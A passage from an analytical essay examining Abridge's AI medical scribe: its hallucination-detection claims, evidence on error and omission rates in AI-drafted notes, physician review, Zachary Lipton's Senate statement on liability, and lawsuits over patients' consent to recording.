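This is the misuse of language that Lipton and Steinhardt had complained about. Lipton may not have written either announcement, but he was one of the two speakers at the webinar. (The notice also calls him a co-founder.)

### What the 97% leaves out

The most important missing number is the false alarm rate. A detector that flagged every claim in every note would catch 100% of the unsupported ones but would be useless. GPT-4o might also have caught more if instructed to flag anything doubtful, so two catch rates alone don't show which detector is better. In Abridge's first white paper, Oberst and colleagues named both recall (the catch rate) and precision (the share of flags that are correct), but the second white paper reports only recall.

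False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. At that rate, 1,000 sentences would include about 15 unsupported ones, and a detector that caught 97% of them would find 14 or 15. If it also flagged 5% of the other 985, it would raise about 49 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The corrector might dismiss most of these false alarms, but it might delete true content in response to the rest.

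Liang and colleagues also define five levels of support and three of severity, but report a single catch rate. Readers can't tell whether the missed claims were trivial details or wrong doses, or whether reasonable inferences counted as unsupported.

The test may have been easier than real use, because some of its claims were altered on purpose and these might be easier to spot than the mistakes a drafting model makes by itself. If Abridge altered its training examples in a similar way, its detector would also have had an advantage over GPT-4o.

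GPT-4o was also a weak baseline. OpenAI released it in May 2024, so it was more than a year old when the white paper came out, and it is very dated now. Liang and colleagues don't say how they prompted it. Lipton had good reason to report this, because he had found in his own study of medical models that tuning the prompt for only one of the models being compared can make that model look much better than it is.

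Abridge has since developed the checks further and now calls them "Editors". In its 2026 technical series, Abridge says it validates the Editors and sorts users' feedback into more than 50 categories of error. The introduction to the series gives no new error rates. The company also launched a dashboard that shows partner health systems the kinds of results it uses internally, according to Abridge's *Context-Aware Clinical Intelligence Available to Every Clinician at Partner Health Systems*. Customers may therefore see figures that the 2025 white paper left out.

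The white paper's boldest claim is that the automatic checks and the clinician's review together ensure "factual accuracy" in the signed notes that enter the record. The paper doesn't measure errors in those notes, and it says itself that no guardrail is perfect. Lipton, who co-wrote "Troubling Trends", should probably have insisted on a weaker word than "ensures".

### How often drafts contain errors

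A 97% catch rate could leave many errors or hardly any, depending on how many the first drafts contain. Asgari and colleagues offer some evidence on that number, though not for Abridge. Several of them worked for Tortus, a British company that sells an AI scribe, so their study isn't independent of the industry either.

A language model wrote 450 notes from 25 simulated primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and workflow for each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the transcript didn't support. The reviewers rated 84 of these as major, or about one for every five notes, meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

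Omissions were a bigger problem. The notes left out 1,712 clinically relevant remarks, nearly four per note, and 286 of these omissions were major. A detector like Abridge's can't find any of them, because it starts from the claims in the draft.

The overall rate of 1.47% is an average across 18 set-ups with very different results, so the rate for a particular product may be far from it. In one set-up, the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 major hallucinations under a simpler prompt.

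Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* reports that, in live use, 34% of notes had no hallucinations before automatic correction and 86% had none after it. The 34% is much lower than the earlier study would suggest, since its 191 unsupported sentences could affect at most 42% of its 450 notes. Real consultations may be harder than simulated ones, or the company's automatic detector may flag things that doctors would accept. The 86% is probably too high, because Tortus says its system removes 93% of the hallucinations it *detects*, and a note with an undetected one could still count as clean. Even so, buyers need before-and-after figures like these, and Abridge's white paper doesn't give them.

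### The case for allowing inferences

All these rates depend on how hallucination is defined. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that strict matching against the transcript greatly exaggerates the problem. They work at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

An LLM judge graded AI-written notes for 100 visits. When it was told to reject anything the transcript didn't explicitly state, the measured hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it was told to accept paraphrases and medically reasonable inferences, and given access to medical reference sources, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found.

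Many of their examples are convincing. The strict judge rejected "emesis" as a word for vomiting, and "lisinopril" because the patient had called it by its brand name, Zestril. A sensible clinician wouldn't call these errors. But the lenient judge also accepted "consider GI referral if symptoms persist" as standard care. The advice may be good, but the doctor never said it, and the note presents it as her plan.

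Their sample note contains a subtler problem. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years and quit ten years ago. The note gives him a "15 pack-year history", which would be right only if he smoked a pack a day, and nobody asked how much he smoked. The note also puts his age at 54, which isn't in the transcript but could have come from his chart. Official US guidelines recommend lung cancer screening from age 50 for people with at least 20 pack-years who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. If this man smoked a pack and a half a day, he had 22.5 pack-years and should be offered screening, but the note suggests he doesn't qualify.

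A looser definition suits companies that sell scribes. Lyrebird Health, another vendor, defines a hallucination as content that is neither in the transcript nor "inferable" from it, so a wrong but plausible inference might never count. In Augnito's results, the hallucination rate for the same notes is almost four times as high under the strict rules as under the lenient ones.

Abridge has a good reply to this objection. Its scheme separates reasonable inferences from questionable ones and grades the possible harm of both, so a hospital could tolerate harmless inferences and reject any that might affect treatment. This seems better than a strict or lenient yes-or-no test. But it only answers the objection if Abridge publishes results by level and severity, and the white paper doesn't include them.

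It would also help to know how well clinicians agree on how to classify a claim. According to the white paper, the line between a reasonable inference and an unsubstantiated one can be subjective. In the 2024 study of everyday conversations, the two fact-checkers' agreement on which passages were unsupported was only about 67%, on a measure where 100% means they marked the same text. Deciding whether "most clinicians" would feel confident about an inference is probably harder than marking unsupported passages.

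### Comparing AI with human notes

Abridge points out in its white paper that doctors' own notes contain errors too. This is a fair point, since a scribe doesn't have to be perfect to improve on current practice, but the evidence is weak. Abridge cites a 2024 review of 48 studies that looked for errors in medical records, 47 of which found some. This counts studies rather than notes, so a study that found one error in 1,000 records would count the same as one that found errors in all of them. Asgari and colleagues' work on AI notes would also count as one more study that found errors.

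On a page promoting the white paper, Abridge cites a more useful source, a 2020 survey of nearly 30,000 patients. Among those who had read at least one of their notes, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those who said so considered it serious. That is about 9% of the patients who had read a note. Patients can be wrong about what is a mistake and can miss mistakes that a doctor would notice.

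The closest comparison with human-written notes comes from Asgari and colleagues, who cite an estimate that those notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Their AI-written notes averaged 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions. That suggests a good AI scribe's drafts could already be about as complete as a doctor's own notes and contain fewer false statements. However, different reviewers counted the errors and omissions in the two sets of notes, and they may have used different definitions. The AI notes were also unedited drafts, which a doctor would still have to check.

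## Trust, physician review and who is responsible

A doctor can correct a draft only if she notices its errors. She was at the visit, which helps, but it may have lasted 40 minutes, and she may be reading the draft at the end of a long day. Lipton's answer is to make checking quick. On the Super Data Science Podcast in 2024, he described "a level of trust that comes almost from not having to trust us".

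### Checking a sentence against the recording

Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that when a doctor highlights any text in the note, the software highlights the matching passage in a transcript panel. She can then double-click that passage to hear the original audio.

People worry that AI hallucinates, Lipton said, but "nobody's worried that microphones hallucinate". Linked Evidence lets a doctor check a draft against the recording. Suppose the draft says that the patient once had a myocardial infarction, and the doctor doesn't remember this coming up. If the patient said "heart attack", searching the transcript for "infarction" would find nothing, but Linked Evidence should still take her to the right words and let her listen to them.

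This avoids the main problem he had raised in "Mythos" with explanations produced after the fact. Linked Evidence is meant to show what people said in the room, not how the model arrived at a sentence. But software also selects the passage to show, and it can select badly. The patient who said Prozac then corrected himself to Lexapro, for example. If the draft lists Prozac and the link leads to his first answer, the doctor will see apparent confirmation unless she reads on. Lipton said that doctors get right to the evidence "99% of the time", but he was speaking off the cuff and didn't say how Abridge had measured it.

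A bigger limitation is that Linked Evidence requires the doctor to start from text already in the note, so, like the automatic checks, it can't show her what the note leaves out. Omissions were the more common fault in the Tortus study of simulated consultations. Abridge also lets doctors search the transcript by keyword, but that only helps a doctor who already suspects something is missing. Doctors also can't use the recording to confirm an examination finding they never said aloud, or to check whether the patient's account of his history was right.

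### What Lipton asked the Senate for

In November 2023 Lipton submitted a statement, *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held on AI policy. He said he was writing in a personal capacity (Lipton, 2023), but Abridge presumably approved of the statement, since it republished it on its blog in March 2025.

Lipton asked for rules specific to each application. He thought that telling AI developers to make their systems safe and trustworthy was like passing a law that tells people to "be good". He also thought more demanding general rules could be wasteful or even counterproductive in settings they didn't fit.

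He also wanted rules to target outcomes. President Biden's executive order on AI, then about a week old, defined foundation models partly by their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Lipton called this brittle, because few researchers would be shocked if a model with a tenth as many parameters performed equally well a year later.

Lipton opposed requiring "explainable AI" for a similar reason. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, generally give conflicting answers. He wrote that they had also failed most tests of whether they help people. He approved of "red teaming", in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but thought the term was too vague to put into policy and called it more of a "vibe".

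He asked lawmakers for defined terms and measured results, as he had asked researchers in his academic work. This could be inconvenient for Abridge, because a regulator who followed his advice on scribes would probably ask how many serious errors remain in signed notes, and neither of the company's white papers reports that number.

### Two chatbots and a scribe

Lipton's argument about liability compares two uses of a medical chatbot. It goes roughly like this:

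1. In the first case, a chatbot diagnoses a patient and issues a treatment plan, which goes into the record and takes effect without a doctor. The developer's actions directly affect the patient, and no doctor has a chance to step in.
2. All liability must therefore rest with those "developing and deploying" the chatbot.
3. In the second case, a doctor asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses and then makes the decision herself. The chatbot may be wrong or invent research, but it can affect the patient only through her.
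4. This is hard to distinguish from a doctor using Google, which also turns up wrong information. Google seldom has to answer for malpractice, because we trust doctors to judge sources and check facts.
5. How much agency the human decision-maker keeps must therefore influence who is liable.

The word "deploying" matters in the second step because it would presumably make a hospital that used the autonomous chatbot liable along with the developer. Lipton's conclusion is fairly cautious, since he didn't say that the doctor should bear all the liability in the second case, and he left room for "healthy debate" about everything in between.

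The comparison with Google is the weakest step in the argument. A doctor who searches the web can see whose page she's reading, but a chatbot may blend several sources or cite one that doesn't exist. US law also largely shields search engines from liability for other people's content, but that protection may not cover text written by a company's own model. Google's record in court is therefore weak evidence about how the law should treat chatbots.

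Lipton didn't apply the argument to AI scribes, which don't fit either case neatly:

| | Autonomous chatbot | Assistive chatbot | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A diagnosis and treatment plan | Possible diagnoses | A draft of the medical record |
| What happens to an error | It affects the patient directly | It matters if the doctor acts on it | It enters the record if the doctor signs without noticing |
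| What the doctor can check against | No doctor is involved | Her knowledge and other sources | Her memory, the transcript and the audio |

Suppose the doctor said 0.5 mg of semaglutide and the draft lists 5 mg. She has the final say, just as she would if she had found the wrong dose through a web search. But the web result would go no further unless she used it, while the error in the draft will stay where the next clinician will look unless she notices it.

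But she's well placed to catch it. She knows what dose she prescribed, whereas she may not know whether an unfamiliar search result is right. The scribe is therefore probably closer to the assistive chatbot, at least when the doctor has time to read the draft properly.

But responsibility should also depend on who can find and fix errors, not only on human agency. Each doctor sees only her own drafts, while Abridge can look for patterns across millions of visits. If its software sometimes misplaced decimal points, the company would be much better able to find the cause and fix it. That is a reason to share liability, with the doctor answering for errors that a reasonable review would catch and the developer for recurring faults that it knew about or should have found. Lipton's principle is compatible with this division but doesn't lead to it, because it concerns only how much control the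 human keeps.

Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned that AI could cause liability law to "penalize the wrong actors" and leave victims without compensation. Arnold was writing about AI generally, but a rule that blamed every error on whoever signed the note could have that effect.

Such a rule would also suit Abridge, whose users sign everything. Lipton disclosed this interest by giving his company title at the top of the statement, and having an interest doesn't make his argument wrong. His principle would also count against Abridge if its software began to act without a doctor's approval.

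### Reviewing drafts that are usually right

The value of a doctor's signature depends on how carefully the doctor reads the note before signing. Lipton warned in 2024 that people may over-rely on a technology once it "starts working really well". His remedy was to make fact-checking so easy that the doctor stays "in the driver's seat".

Easy checking helps a doctor who doubts the draft, but an over-reliant doctor has no doubts to prompt her to check. If the drafts improve, she'll find fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for the next one. Lipton also said that Abridge's own reviewers struggle to tell which of two notes is more faithful without going back to the conversation. The treating doctor remembers her own conversation with the patient, but a fluent draft could still mislead her about details she has half forgotten.

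The physician also can't check everything. Lipton talked about doctors who had already written up 15 visits that day, and the notes in the Tortus study averaged about 29 sentences. If checking a sentence with Linked Evidence took five seconds (a guess, and probably an optimistic one), checking all of them would take about 36 minutes, more than the 21 minutes a day that clinicians saved in the UW Health trial.

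Doctors therefore have to choose which sentences to check, and the software could help them choose. Abridge's detector already assesses how well the conversation supports each claim, so the company could flag the questionable inferences that remain in the draft. It could also ask doctors to confirm new diagnoses and doses one at a time, which would take much less time than checking the whole note.

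Abridge's claim that signed notes are accurate depends partly on physician review, which the company calls essential, according to HIT Consultant. Suppose the automatic checks miss 3 unsupported claims in every 100. If doctors catch half of those, 1.5 remain, but if they catch only a tenth, 2.7 remain, and the review has added little.

Abridge could directly measure how well doctors catch errors by putting known errors into drafts of simulated visits, having doctors review them under ordinary time pressure, and counting how many errors are left when they sign. This would be much more informative than counting edits.

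### From drafting notes to suggesting care

In the 2024 interview, Krohn wondered whether doctors might one day be unnecessary for many recommendations. Lipton replied that taking them out of the loop is "not something that I aspire to". He compared Abridge to "the world's smartest auto-complete" and said placing medication orders without a doctor's review would be a very different kind of action.

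But he did want to help doctors make better decisions. He imagined software that would let them look back over their visits and see how many questions they had asked, or which other treatments doctors in their specialty might have recommended, with links to the medical literature.

His later public remarks focused more on the visit itself. Abridge's *OpenAI Podcast* (2025) quotes him on supporting doctors "for the entirety of their visits". In a February 2026 interview with STAT's Brittany Trang, he discussed the company's work on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on a patient's care. The interview also covered billing codes, insurers' prior authorization and competition from Epic, the EHR company. *Abridge CTO on Epic and what's after AI scribing* (Aguilar, 2026) summarises it.

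Lipton made his strongest forecast in Bloomberg Intelligence's *Abridge Moving AI From Scribing to Clinical Workflows*, where he predicted that 2026 would bring a "fundamental, agentic transformation of the workflow". "Agentic" usually describes software that carries out several steps towards a goal on its own. But the term is vague about which steps need a person's approval, which matters most under Lipton's own view of liability.

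By August 2026, Nedoszytko was describing clinical decision support as a new Abridge product (*What a Clinician-Builder at Abridge Actually Builds*, 2026). Older decision support consisted mostly of rule-based pop-up alerts, which doctors grew tired of. Rao told Health Tech Nerds Radio that Abridge instead uses the context of the visit to offer relevant cues from the medical literature without interrupting.

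This looks more like a wider product than a change of view. Lipton had sketched much of it in 2024. Abridge said in its June 2026 statement that it generates orders "for clinician review", so it hasn't crossed the line he drew. Its published principles still put the clinician's judgment at the centre.

However, Lipton's 2024 example was mainly about learning from past visits, whereas the new product can influence a decision before the doctor makes it. Doctors will also find its advice harder to check. They can use Linked Evidence to confirm that a patient with heart failure mentioned swollen ankles, but not that a higher dose of a diuretic is the right response. A link to a journal article may help, but reading one during a visit takes much longer than replaying a sentence. The comparison with a web search is also weaker here, because the doctor may not have asked for the suggestion.

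Abridge's marketing also fits poorly with Lipton's warning about over-reliance. The company advertises "finalized notes", though it also calls them "ready for review", and says that "the work is done" before the clinician sits down. In Lipton's account, the doctor still has important work to do.

### Did the patient agree to the recording?

Doctors can check notes this way only because Abridge records the visit. Lipton told the Senate that his biggest privacy concerns were familiar ones, such as secure storage, access controls and honouring data contracts. He said AI added the risk that a model might memorise one patient's details and repeat them in output that others could see. He suggested testing models for this and training them only on de-identified data, from which developers have removed names and other identifying details.

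He wanted new privacy rules to focus on such novel risks, and was wary of calls to rethink how companies collect, use and keep data. He didn't discuss whether patients consent to the recording, perhaps because companies that employ human scribes faced the same question long before language models. But AI scribes have made recording far more common, and patients have since sued over it.

Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, began using Abridge in April 2025. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at one of its clinics that July, and he says he learned it had been recorded only when he read his notes. He filed a proposed class action against Sharp in late November, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

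de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, describes a further allegation that bears directly on trust in the notes. Saucedo says that Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this hadn't happened. If he's right, a false statement got past both the automatic checks and the clinician who signed the note. Abridge's own scheme would class it as unmentioned, since nobody had said anything of the kind. The sentence might have come from a template rather than a language model, but that would make little difference to a patient whose record says he agreed.

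Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order blocking the tool's use without proper consent. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp has declined to comment, and the case appears to be unresolved.

In April 2026 three more patients sued Sutter Health and two MemorialCare organisations in federal court in California. In their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they say they didn't know Abridge was capturing their visits. The law firm Alston & Bird lists only healthcare providers as defendants, not Abridge. A class action in Pennsylvania, which apparently also concerns Abridge, relies on the state's wiretapping law, according to O'Brien's *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (2026).

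HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, doesn't require patients' consent for this use. According to HIPAA Journal, a hospital can send the data to Abridge if the two have signed a suitable agreement. A hospital could therefore comply with HIPAA and still break a state's recording law.

Patients may be uneasy even where hospitals ask for consent. Kaiser Permanente says its clinicians must get consent before they use Abridge, but The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) quotes a Kaiser patient who feared that intimate conversations could reach employers or relatives. A Kaiser social worker said some of her patients with HIV don't even want the diagnosis in their chart.

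Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* describes a federal lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The plaintiffs claim that Abridge used children's visits to improve its products and that the hospital didn't properly tell parents. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Lipton's focus on what AI models might leak was too narrow to cover parental consent. De-identification, his preferred remedy, would make a model less likely to reveal a child's details, but it wouldn't settle whether the parents had agreed to this use of the conversation.

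Consent to an AI scribe may not cover later products. When Dayton Children's was introducing Abridge in 2025, local media reported that the hospital wasn't using it to advise on treatment. A parent who accepted a note-taking tool on those terms might think differently about one that recommends treatment.

Patients also have less access to the evidence than their doctors do. A Washington state judge has ruled that patients have no right to ambient AI recordings and likened the audio to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Saucedo says Sharp told him his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. Prompt deletion protects patients' privacy, but if a patient finds a mistake in his notes six months later, he and his doctor may have no recording to check it against.
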